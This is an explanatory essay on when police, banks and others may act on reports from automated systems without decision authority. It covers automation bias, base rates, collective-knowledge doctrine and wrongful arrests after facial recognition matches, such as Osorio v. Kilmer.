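# When people may act on reports from automated systems that have no authority to decide

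## Reports, decisions and the duty to check

Many automated systems can only report. They match a face against a list of wanted people, mark a file as probably illegal, score a borrower or propose a target, and a person with the power to act then decides what to do. Police forces, banks, hospitals, online services and armies all work this way to some extent. When the report is wrong and the person accepts it, somebody may lose an afternoon, a loan, a job or their life, and it is often unclear who should have caught the mistake.

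Live facial recognition is a simple case. Between June and October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans in public places, with cameras that compared each passing face against a list of people the police were looking for. When a face resembled one on the list closely enough, the software raised an alert. Officers then compared the two images themselves and decided whether to approach and speak to the person. The software reports only a possible match, and an officer decides whether to make an arrest. *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Western Australian Police Force's public page on the trial, states that an alert is "not, by itself, grounds to arrest".

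An alert like this is a flag, meaning any output by which an automated system reports a person, object or event for human attention, such as a match, score or hit. Decision authority, which the officer has and the software lacks, is the legal or organisational power to take the step that affects someone, such as an arrest, a refusal or a strike.

Verification means checking whether a flag is correct before acting on it, as when an officer compares the pictures or asks for a driving licence. Corroboration is further evidence for the same conclusion that does not depend on the flag, such as a bank record showing that the suspect was in the right town on the right day. How much of each the police need depends on what they are using the software for. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that a live camera may help officers find someone whose identity they already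 know and for whom they hold a warrant, so they then need to make sure they have stopped the right person. A search of stored photographs may instead give the police their first possible name for a stranger on a surveillance video. The op-ed proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect the person to the offence without the match. If there is none, the police have an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, action against a person.

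Some checks on an automated report seem independent of it but aren't. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how investigators in Jacksonville ran footage of a man selling a stolen car through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". The only other investigative step that came to light was a photo line-up, which they showed to the buyer and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent nearly three months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, and the sheriff has said that he would throw out an investigator who offered him a match as probable cause. But the line-up added very little to the match. As the American Civil Liberties Union explained in a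 lawsuit over another Jacksonville match, the software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness who picks the same face is responding to the same resemblance that the software detected. The time cards were independent evidence, and they indicated that Richardson was not the seller.

Trained people skip such checks partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people in aviation and monitoring work overlook problems that the system failed to flag and follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Some miss signs of a problem, while others assume the system's judgement is better than their own. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their choices, as experiments with doctors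 reading medical images have also found. The European Union's AI Act, quoted on this point in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires human overseers to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. In London in 2024, police stopped a man named Shaun Thompson after a false match and held him for about half an hour, although, according to South West Londoner, he showed them several identity documents. It is hard to tell from outside whether this was automation bias or ordinary police caution, but people influenced by automation bias discount contrary evidence of this kind.

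### Reliability, permission and responsibility

Arguments about cases like these often make no progress because people treat three questions as one: whether the flag is reliable, whether this person may act on it, and who is accountable if it is wrong.

Any combination of answers is possible. In the Western Australian trial about 97% of the alerts were correct, but the force still did not let its officers arrest anyone on an alert alone. An officer can also have full legal permission to act on a flag and find nothing of what it reported. When an officer has met the legal standard and the person arrested turns out to be innocent, the lawfulness of the arrest does not settle whether the force or the supplier owes that person anything. Lungu and Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers who study police use of AI, note that suppliers or agencies usually set, quietly, the level of confidence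 at which a system raises an alert. The officer who receives the alert may never have heard of the setting. One condition for holding a person responsible, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls tracing, is that the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. An officer who sees only a photograph and a score probably does not meet that condition.

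### How much suspicion for how large a step

United States law has fairly settled terms for how much evidence police need before they act. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion. An arrest or a warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a particular person committed a crime or that evidence is in a particular place. The civil standard of more likely than not is higher still, and the highest is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires. FLETC, which trains federal police, teaches these standards as a flight of stairs, where the stair an officer has reached determines what the officer may do.

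EBSCO's *Reasonable suspicion* says that a bulge at the waistband of a man with a known record of weapons offences gives reasonable suspicion of a concealed handgun, but that looking like a hippie doesn't give reasonable suspicion that a stranger is carrying drugs. Reasonable suspicion requires less evidence than probable cause, and Police Magazine quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in *Alabama v. White* that the evidence can also be less reliable. So a mediocre flag from an automated system might justify a few questions on the street but fall well short of justifying an arrest.

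EBSCO's *Probable cause* explains that probable cause can come from what officers see or from what others, including witnesses and informants, tell them. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, one officer can also act on what another officer knows. A flag from a machine is like an informant's tip in that its worth depends on the source's track record. Dogs are the closest thing to a machine that the Supreme Court has considered in detail.

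In *Florida v. Harris* (2013, full text on FindLaw), an officer stopped a truck for an expired number plate, and the driver refused a search. A drug-detection dog then alerted to the truck. The officer searched it and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had required records of how often the dog had alerted in the field when no drugs turned up. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that probable cause requires only a "fair probability", and that a dog's good results in controlled tests can be enough if the defendant does not undermine them. The Court distrusted field records because nobody notices when a dog misses drugs and no search follows, and because an alert to a car without drugs may be a correct response to a lingering smell. The defendant must still have a chance to challenge the testing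 or to show that something was wrong with the particular alert, for instance that the handler cued the dog.

The Court declined to set a numerical standard. The privacy group EPIC highlights the Court's remark that probable cause cannot be reduced to "precise definition or quantification".

The more harm an action would do if the flag were wrong, the more checking one should usually expect before it. This rule of thumb underlies the staircase and applies well beyond American policing. Suppose that acting on a false flag does nine times the damage of ignoring a true one. Then acting does less damage on average only if the flag is more than 90% likely to be correct. Courts do not calculate this way, but Lungu and Johnson make the same point about legal standards of proof, which they describe as a society's judgement of how much uncertainty it will accept before it uses its authority.

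Urgency is a reason to check less before acting. If the flag reports a gun in a crowd, ten minutes of careful checking may be too long, and some police agencies argue that acting on an imperfect signal is better than missing a serious threat. The objection is that a lower threshold puts more innocent people in front of armed officers. Doctors openly accept the same trade-off in some tests for infectious disease, which produce extra false positives so as to miss fewer contagious people, but a professional then looks at each case. Urgency shortens the time for checking but does not make the flag more likely to be true, so it best supports a fast first look, with more serious steps depending on what the officers find.

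### One million scans

The likelihood that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. The base rate is often tiny. According to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*, a barrister for London's Metropolitan Police told the High Court that finding wanted people in the city was like looking for stray needles in an enormous haystack.

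In an invented example, a system examines 1,000,000 camera images for guns, and 10 of the images contain one. It detects 99% of the guns. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand images that contain no gun.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun present | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| No gun | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 1,010 | about 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

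About 10 flags are correct and 1,000 are wrong, so only about 1% of the flagged images show a gun. The system rarely errs on any one image, but false alarms outnumber correct flags because 999,990 images have no gun and only ten do.

Suppose a person reviews every flagged image and confirms every real gun but only one false alarm in a hundred, so she is 100 times as likely to confirm a true flag as a false one. She then confirms 10 of the 1,000 wrong flags, along with all 10 correct ones. The chance that a confirmed flag is right rises from about 1% to about 50%, which can plausibly be called a "fair probability". This depends on her judgement being independent of the software's. If an umbrella looks like a rifle in that frame, it may look like one to her as well, and she will confirm more than one false alarm in a hundred. If she were only 10 times as likely to confirm a true flag as a false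 one, the chance would be about 9%.

The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate (the share of real targets that the system flags) and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the example *b* is 0.00001, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 0.0098, or just under 1%.

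A false-positive rate of 0.1% is plausible. The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) reported false alerts for at most 1 in 1,000 faces scanned, and described this as a "very low chance" of a mistake. The technology has since improved a great deal. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, the gun example would produce 3 wrong flags and 10 correct ones, so about three in four flags would be right. Flags for rare targets can therefore be useful, provided that false positives are rarer still. The officers' checks also seem to have worked, since the force says in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that none of the false alerts led to an arrest. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people,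 which the force attributes to a very small sample. It may be right, but the error rate for some groups can be higher than the average, and POST cites 2025 tests in which a different police system, used to search stored images, had more false positives for Black and Asian faces.

Even an accurate system can still produce mostly false alerts when very few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that cameras at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces in six months and produced a single alert, which was false. The trial used the same algorithm as Western Australia's, and its false alerts were rarer, at one per half a million faces scanned against about one per 150,000. One alert is too few to estimate anything from, but the most likely reason the trial found no one is that hardly anyone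 on the watchlist passed the cameras, since the railway police say they deliberately started with a limited list.

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

A claim that a system is "99% accurate" could refer to its detection rate, the share of all its outputs that are right, or the share of its flags that are right. The gun detector above is right on 99.9% of images, but 99% of its flags are wrong. A detector that never raised a flag would be right on 99.999% of images. Western Australia's police give their 9 incorrect alerts as 0.00065%, which is a share of all the faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of the 292 alerts that were incorrect, which is about 3%. Richardson's "85 percent" was a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces are according to a particular program, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

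Even a correct positive predictive value does not settle whether anyone may act, because the same figure can be high enough to justify questioning someone in the street but far too low to justify holding them overnight in a cell. Controlled tests of the kind the Court favoured in *Harris* cannot supply this value, because they measure how often a detector alerts when the target is present and when it is absent, but not how common the target is where the police will use the detector. This mattered little in Harris's case, since the dog, Aldo, sniffed one truck, whose driver was already shaking and had refused a search. When a camera examines everyone who walks past, the police have no such grounds for suspicion beforehand, so identical test results would justify much less confidence in its flags.

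## Relying on a colleague's knowledge: police and company rules

An officer who acts on a flag from software is in much the same position as one who hears over the radio that a colleague wants somebody arrested, because neither has seen the evidence. Since the 1960s, American courts have been working out when an officer may act on a colleague's word and what happens if the colleague was wrong. The leading cases predate modern artificial intelligence, but they are the closest American law comes to a general rule on acting on a report whose basis the recipient cannot see.

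### A bulletin without evidence behind it

The Supreme Court's *Whiteley v. Warden, Wyoming State Penitentiary* (1971) arose from a night of burglaries in Saratoga in November 1964. Acting on an informer's tip, the county sheriff swore a complaint against two men, Harold Whiteley and Jack Daley. The complaint stated that they had broken into a bar, but it didn't mention the tip or give any other reason for believing this. A justice of the peace issued an arrest warrant anyway. The sheriff then put out a radio bulletin with the men's names, descriptions and tattoos and the car they were probably driving. Late that night a patrolman in Laramie, in another county, relied on the bulletin to stop the car and arrest both men. The car contained burglar's tools and old coins from a hardware shop. A jury convicted Whiteley, who received a life sentence as a habitual criminal.

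The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the arrest was unlawful and that the trial court should have excluded the coins and tools. The patrolman was entitled to act on the bulletin, because police who receive one may assume that the officer who sent it had proper grounds. But the arrest was still unlawful because nothing in the record showed that the sheriff had more than an unexplained tip, and he could not make up for that by having another officer carry out the arrest.

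The Laramie officers checked the two men against the bulletin. The car matched, one officer recognised Daley, and the other man fitted Whiteley's description and gave a false name when they stopped him. The Court found that these details showed, at most, that the sheriff or his informer knew the two men and their car. The details confirmed that these were the men in the bulletin but did not connect them with a burglary. An officer who compares a face with a watchlist photograph is making the same kind of check. If whoever put the person on the list had no good reason to, even a perfect match does not justify an arrest.

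Justice Black, dissenting, called the decision "a gross and wholly indefensible miscarriage of justice". He thought the sheriff had a good deal more than the tip, including his own inspection of the scene and a description of the burglars' car that included part of its plate number. The majority replied that no witness had testified to seeing the car near the scene. The justices could argue about what the sheriff had known that morning because he had testified four times at the trial.

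In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), a unanimous Supreme Court extended the rule from arrests to brief stops, in an opinion by Justice O'Connor. Two armed men had robbed a tavern near Cincinnati. Six days later, an informant told a local officer that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car. The officer took a written statement and sent a "wanted flyer" to other police departments in the area. Police across the river in Covington, Kentucky, later stopped Hensley because of the flyer and found guns in his car.

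An appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful. One of its reasons, according to the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the United States*, was that the flyer did not give the Covington officers enough facts to judge for themselves whether Hensley was a reasonable suspect. The Supreme Court decided that they did not need those facts. If the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion, other officers could rely on it to stop Hensley briefly, as long as the stop was not significantly more intrusive than one the issuing department could have made. Officers who must act fast cannot be expected to question colleagues about the reasons for every request. Automated alerts seldom come with their reasons attached, so *Hensley* removes one possible objection to acting on them, although in that case the reasons existed and an identifiable police officer had them in writing.

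### Records that nobody corrected

In both of those cases a human investigator had decided that somebody was a suspect, but the Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) concerned an arrest based on a computer record. A Phoenix police officer, Bryan Sargent, stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street and typed his name into the patrol car's terminal. The screen showed an outstanding warrant for a minor offence, so Sargent arrested him. Evans dropped a hand-rolled cigarette that smelled of marijuana, and officers found a bag of the drug under a seat. But a judge had cancelled the warrant 17 days before the arrest. The court's clerks were supposed to telephone the sheriff's office so that staff there could delete the entry, but neither office had a record of such a call.

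Arizona conceded that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment, the part of the United States Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The parties disputed whether the exclusionary rule applied, under which courts refuse to hear some evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. Seven of the nine justices let the prosecution use the marijuana. They reasoned that the rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that throwing out the evidence would hardly influence a court clerk, who has no stake in the outcome of a prosecution. The chief clerk had testified that this kind of error happened once every three or four years. There was also no sign that Sargent had acted unreasonably in believing what his screen showed.

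*Evans* separates two questions that *Whiteley* had answered together: whether an arrest was lawful and whether the resulting evidence can be used. A false record can make an arrest unlawful without making the evidence unusable. This considerably reduces the protection of the person arrested. Even when evidence can be excluded, that does not help someone on whom the police find nothing.

O'Connor agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. Her concurrence (available in the O'Connor Institute's online library) distinguishes the clerk's mistake from the police's decision to rely on the record system at all. She thought it would surely be unreasonable to rely on a system that has no mechanism for keeping its records accurate over time and that routinely leads to false arrests. The police were entitled to the advantages of powerful databases, she wrote, but could not rely on them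 "blindly". This shifts attention from the officer to the department that chose the system. Sargent could not have known that nobody had made the telephone call, but a police chief can find out how often a system is wrong before giving it to officers.

In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police made the mistake themselves. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked about warrants for Bennie Dean Herring, and a clerk at the sheriff's department in neighbouring Dale County found one on her computer. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck. Within minutes, the Dale County clerk discovered that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the evidence was admissible. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an isolated, negligent error at some distance from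 the arrest does not justify excluding evidence, although reckless record-keeping or deliberately false entries could. The dissenters replied that the risk of losing evidence encourages police departments to keep their databases accurate, much as liability for negligence encourages care elsewhere.

The Justice Department's brief in *Herring v. United States* argued that the case gave the Court no opportunity to consider large information systems that many police agencies share. That was fair, since the dispute concerned one stale entry in one county's files, and it is a reason to be careful about applying *Herring* to software. A program with a known rate of false matches makes errors regularly because of how it works and where somebody has set the threshold, so its errors are not isolated in the same sense. A department that keeps using such a program after learning that most of its flags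 are wrong could not easily describe the next wrong flag as a clerical slip.

### One colleague's facts and several colleagues' fragments

When one officer knows the facts and directs another to act, lawyers speak of vertical collective knowledge. *Whiteley* and *Hensley* were both about this form. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Rapheal Seay* (2021), an order from the federal appeals court in Chicago that does not count as precedent, applies a three-step test from one of the court's earlier decisions:

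1. The officer who makes the stop objectively relies on the information received.
2. The officer who provides the information personally knows the facts that supply the required level of suspicion.
3. The stop is no more intrusive than the officer who asked for it could lawfully have made.

In that case a drug task force was watching Rapheal Seay in northwest Indiana. Officer Kyle Shiparski saw what looked like a drug deal and then saw Seay roll through two stop signs. He told the others, and Officer Matthew Babcock, who was a couple of blocks away and had seen none of this, pulled Seay over. A dog alerted to the car and officers found a handgun. Babcock's written report named a different colleague as his source, and he later testified that he wasn't certain who had asked for the stop, because many officers were talking at once by radio and mobile phone. The Seventh Circuit held that the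 confusion about the source did not matter, because an officer with first-hand knowledge had passed it on and the law did not require Babcock to say exactly which one.

In the horizontal form, no single officer knows enough, so a court adds together what several officers know to see whether it amounts to reasonable suspicion or probable cause. In *Commonwealth v. Privette* (2023), Justice Gaziano wrote for the highest court in Massachusetts that the vertical form had caused little controversy but that courts were split over the horizontal form. Some federal appeals courts and many states require officers to pass on the relevant facts before the stop. Others require only enough communication to show that the officers were working together. A minority, which had included Massachusetts, added up everything the investigators knew even if they had never spoken to one another.

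A federal appeals court had warned in an earlier case that the loosest version may encourage an officer who knows she lacks grounds for a search to go ahead anyway, hoping that a teammate turns out to have known something that helps to justify it. The defence in *Privette* wanted the court to abolish horizontal knowledge altogether for this reason. A practical argument for keeping some of it is that officers chasing an armed man cannot stop to tell each other what they have seen.

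The facts of *Privette* show how much can depend on whether officers share information by radio. At 3:35 on a wet August morning in 2018, Boston police received a report of an armed robbery at a petrol station. Officer Brian Doherty drove through about nine empty streets while listening to the police channel, and seven minutes after the report he stopped David Privette one street away from the robbery. Privette had facial hair, as did the robber according to later broadcasts that Doherty may not have heard. Lieutenant Darrell Dwan had heard them, and had been reporting on the same channel as he searched. A third officer, Luis Lopez, had also found nobody in the streets he searched, but there was no evidence that he had told anyone before the stop.

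The court counted Dwan's knowledge, but not Lopez's, towards Doherty's suspicion. It held that under the Massachusetts constitution, officers can pool what they know only if they are pursuing the same objective in a joint investigation and are in close and continuous communication about it. The officer who makes the stop must also know at least some of the critical facts. Privette still lost, because he broadly matched the description and was on the robber's reported escape route minutes after the crime, which was enough for reasonable suspicion even without the facial hair.

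John Hayes (2023), in an article also titled *Commonwealth v. Privette*, points out that the court justified its rule largely by the needs of officers in hot pursuit, so one could argue that officers deserve less latitude in slower investigations. Hayes works for the public defence agency that represented Privette, though he took no part in the case. He expects radio recordings, dispatch logs and body-camera footage to become essential evidence, because they can show who told what to whom before the stop. Prosecutors must also prove that the original information was reliable, however many officers shared it.

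Police software often does this kind of adding up automatically. A program might combine a number-plate sighting, an old arrest report and the time of a burglary into one alert, although none of the three means much alone. If the officer receives the alert and the underlying facts before making the stop, they resemble Dwan's radio reports. Facts in a database that nobody consulted resemble what Lopez saw, and probably should not count. The worry about gambling is greater with databases than with colleagues. Lopez had searched only a few streets, whereas a big enough collection of records will contain something suspicious about many people. If prosecutors could search those records after an arrest for facts the officer never had, they could justify almost any arrest.

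### Can software be the officer who knows?

The *Seay* test fits software badly. An officer can rely on an alert, but the test also requires a colleague who personally knows the facts, and a program is not a colleague. The comparison with what the requesting officer could have done fits even worse, because software has no power to stop anyone. Read literally, the test would never allow a stop based on a request from software.

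That reading may be too literal. *Hensley* let officers act without hearing the reasons for a request, and *Seay* did not make them identify who had sent it. Both decisions let officers act quickly on information that the police already had. A photograph of a number plate is surely at least as good as Babcock's memory of a crowded radio channel. A court could adapt the test by asking what a human officer with the same information could lawfully have done. Software can also keep a complete log of what it reported and when, which would have quickly settled the argument about Babcock's source.

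The main objection is that *Whiteley* depends on being able to question the source. The sheriff could be questioned, so a court could find out that he had given the magistrate only a bare conclusion. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a score, but may be able to question the engineer who built the program. The engineer, however, knows nothing about the suspect, and the police may know little about how the program weighs its data. An inquiry into the basis for the flag could then produce only a number, which would be no more informative than the sheriff's complaint that named two men and asserted that they were burglars.

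The computers in *Evans* and *Herring* did not raise this difficulty, because they only relayed a decision that a court had once made. Anyone who doubted the entry could look for the warrant. A facial match or a risk score is a conclusion that no person had reached before the software produced it. Michael Rich (2016) concentrates on this difference in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*. He uses the term automated suspicion algorithms for programs that apply machine learning to government data to identify people who are probably involved in crime, by looking for correlations between innocent conduct and criminal activity. He argues that these programs are legally new because they determine when established facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, a step that only humans had performed before.

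Rich concludes that existing doctrine is inadequate for these programs and proposes ways outside the courts to ensure that they are accurate and effective. There is a good case for looking beyond judges, because they cannot work out from suppression hearings how often the software's flags are right. At these hearings, where a defendant asks the court to exclude evidence, the judge sees one stop at a time, and almost always a stop that turned up something incriminating. People whom the software wrongly flagged and the police let go do not appear.

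A program also uses only the data that somebody has given it. American courts judge suspicion on all the circumstances, including those that suggest innocence. The officer at the roadside may notice that the driver of a flagged car is about eighty, when witnesses described a robber of twenty. A rule that let the flag replace the officer's own judgement would allow her to ignore the driver's age.

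The best argument on the other side rests on *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which a trained dog's alert gave police probable cause to search a truck. If police may act on an alert that the dog cannot explain, a lack of reasons cannot by itself disqualify software that has been tested just as carefully.

But the Court did not treat Aldo as a fellow officer. The handler testified, and the defence could question him. The equivalent for software would be someone in the department who knows how often the software's flags are right under the conditions in which the police use it, and who can defend that figure before a judge. This person would not have to be the officer who makes the stop, because *Hensley* lets her rely on knowledge that a colleague actually has.

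The comparison between a drug dog and face recognition software is still limited, and base rates are only part of the reason. A dog's alert is about whether drugs are in a vehicle now, and a search can usually confirm or refute it within minutes. A match between a suspect and a face on a month-old surveillance video is about where the suspect was then. Arresting him does not reveal whether the match was right, and he may spend weeks in jail before anyone finds out. This is a reason to require more evidence before acting on the match, even if the dog and the software have identical error rates.

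Testing is also harder to carry over from dogs to software. A trainer can test a dog by hiding drugs in some cars and not others, in conditions fairly close to those of a traffic stop. A facial recognition program that does well with clear passport photographs may do much worse with a blurred image taken from above, and a small change to its threshold can alter its error rate without anyone retraining the officers who use it. The defendant may also struggle to see the test results if the supplier claims its methods are a trade secret. A fault in a widely sold program will mislead every police force that buys it, whereas one dog's bad habits affect only the cars it sniffs.

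Courts have begun to hear such disputes, over a misread number plate in *Green v. San Francisco* and a facial recognition match in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Based on the older cases, the most defensible position seems to be that software can supply information but cannot be the officer whose knowledge others rely on. A flag can still contribute to suspicion, sometimes a great deal, if someone in the department can account for its reliability. If no one can, an arrest on the flag alone looks very much like Whiteley's.

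### What a company knows

Police and company cases both raise the question of whether a court can add up fragments of knowledge held by different people in an organisation. Police officers want the court to find that their organisation knew something, because the knowledge justifies what they did, whereas companies usually want it to find that they didn't know, because knowledge can make them guilty.

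The best-known American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to file a report when a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in a single visit by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. Failing to file was a crime only if the bank knew of its duty and wilfully ignored it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their work into small pieces and should not escape a duty because they have divided the relevant knowledge in the same way.

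Critics object that adding employees' knowledge together can convict a company of a state of mind that nobody in it ever had. The federal appeals court in Washington took this view in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. It refused to let the government combine pieces of innocent knowledge, held by employees who might never have been in contact, and treat the result as proof that a company knew its claims were false. The Boston court's decision is easier to defend if read narrowly. That court added up employees' knowledge but still required proof that the bank had acted wilfully, which it thought the jury could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty.

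The rules in *Privette* and *Bank of New England* both put an organisation at a disadvantage when its members don't pass information to the people who need it. Police cannot justify a colleague's stop with facts they kept to themselves, and a company that keeps its employees from sharing what they know cannot use their ignorance as a defence. The *Bank of New England* rule still looks much looser, since the bank's employees did not have to be in communication at all.

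In a more recent case, U.S. Bank had too few people to review the alerts from its software. Banks use such software to mark transactions that may involve laundered money, and employees then investigate and decide whether to send a suspicious activity report to the government. Starting in 2009, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts based on how many its staff could review, when it should have based the limit on risk. Employees tested the policy by reviewing transactions just below the cut-off, and between 30% and 80% of those led to a suspicious activity report. The bank responded by stopping the tests. In February 2018 it agreed to pay a total of $613 million to settle with federal prosecutors in Manhattan and several regulators.

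Two years later the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which enforces the money-laundering rules, imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Subordinates had warned him about the limits and the shortage of staff. He was at fault, whether or not he knew about any particular criminal customer, because he knew enough about the monitoring system to see that it was failing and was senior enough to do something about it.

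The case against the bank was similar. American law requires banks to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and prosecutors could show a wilful breach of that duty from what managers knew about the limits and the tests. They did not need to combine what different employees knew, or to argue that the bank knew the contents of alerts that its software had been prevented from generating.

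Suppose instead that the software had raised all of the alerts and nobody had read them. *Bank of New England* would not clearly help a prosecutor, because each fragment of information in that case was known to some employee, and no employee knows what is in an unread alert. One could argue that the company should count as knowing anyway, because it installed the software to look for crime on its behalf, and a firm cannot usually avoid the effect of a letter by not opening it. But people generally believe what they write in a letter, whereas most of the alerts in a large backlog may be false. If 1% of a company's 100,000 unread alerts are correct, the company has grounds for looking into them but can hardly be said to know which thousand customers are criminals. Treating each alert as knowledge would also give companies a reason to make their software less sensitive, or to switch it off where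 the law allows.

It makes more sense to ask what the managers knew about the backlog. If they have sampled it and found that half the alerts are genuine, they know they are probably handling a lot of dirty money, even though they could not name one guilty customer. If they then leave the rest unread to avoid finding out, the American criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness may apply. It treats someone who deliberately avoids confirming a highly probable fact as if they knew it. A company that has simply fallen behind is careless, which is not enough for an offence that requires knowledge. Managers who have never sampled the backlog can honestly say they don't know what is in it, so a legal duty to test and review alerts, like the one banks have, is likely to achieve more than an argument about the company's state of mind.

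## Arrests based on facial recognition matches

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can use a facial recognition program to compare it with a database of stored photographs. The program turns each face into a set of measurements and returns the people whose measurements are closest to the suspect's, usually with the most similar first. A detective then looks through the list for a plausible candidate. In the Lincoln Journal Star's *City Council approves agreement for LPD to use updated DMV facial recognition*, two employees of the police department in Lincoln, Nebraska, suggest "facial similarity" as a better name for the technology, and it is more accurate.

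A facial recognition search can return people who have little in common apart from their faces. In a Cleveland murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, police used a search by Clearview AI, a company whose software covers billions of photographs copied from social media and mugshot websites. According to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025), the search returned eight pictures. Two showed Qeyeon Tolbert, whom police later arrested. The others included a man riding a bicycle behind a statue in Minneapolis and people tasting chicken wings on YouTube.

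A facial recognition program can return a list of candidates even when the offender isn't in the database, because some stored faces are always closer to the suspect's than others. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) quotes a lawsuit's claim about a Florida police system that, without the real suspect in the database, "all returned candidates are necessarily incorrect". A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but also more likely to contain somebody who looks very much like him. If one person in a million resembles him closely enough to fool a careful detective, a database of ten million people will contain about ten such people.

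Suppose there is a 60% chance that the offender is in the database, and that when he is, the program ranks him first five times out of six. The top candidate is then the offender half the time. That is impressive for a search that begins without a name, and it explains why detectives like the technology. But a detective who arrests the top candidate every time will arrest as many innocent people as guilty ones.

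Even a correct match can lead police to an innocent person. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of Nick, a Jacksonville supermarket manager whose surname the paper withholds. A man trying to meet a 13-year-old girl online unknowingly wrote to an undercover officer and sent photographs he had copied from the internet. Facial recognition correctly identified the man in the photographs as Nick. Deputies arrested him at work, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, the youngest seven months old. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but he had already lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. The match identified the man in the photographs, but the police also needed evidence that he had sent them.

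### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on a case in which the arrested man alleged that a detective had relied only on a facial recognition match. The facts below are allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing.

The Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial reports that on 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she or he thought the man's Texas driving licence was fake. Security cameras filmed his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police ran a still from the video through facial recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot, Alain Vizcay Osorio, but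 the record does not give his reasons. In the images filed with the court, Osorio and the suspect are both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features, haircuts and complexions differ.

To get an arrest warrant, Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot by using investigative tools, compared it with the video and found that the men matched. He didn't mention facial recognition. His department's policy treated a facial recognition match as a lead, which could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

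Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A warrant normally protects an officer from a false arrest claim, since a judge has already approved the arrest. The officer loses that protection if he knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to get the warrant and could not have shown probable cause without them. Only the investigative tools and the resemblance connected Osorio with the crime in Kilmer's statement, and the rest described the crime itself. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Meredith saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. Meredith wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not allow arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

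The grand jury's indictment did not help Kilmer either. An officer who supplies false or misleading evidence can be responsible for a prosecution even when others formally decide to bring it. A detective, a judge and a grand jury had all found grounds to proceed against Osorio. If Osorio's account is right, the judge and grand jury relied on what the detective told them, so all three decisions depended on the same unchecked match.

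Kilmer's best precedent was *Snyder v. United States*, in which the region's federal appeals court held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith said it didn't apply because nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the information there had come from an FBI file. He considered failing to check the FBI's work materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI system's output.

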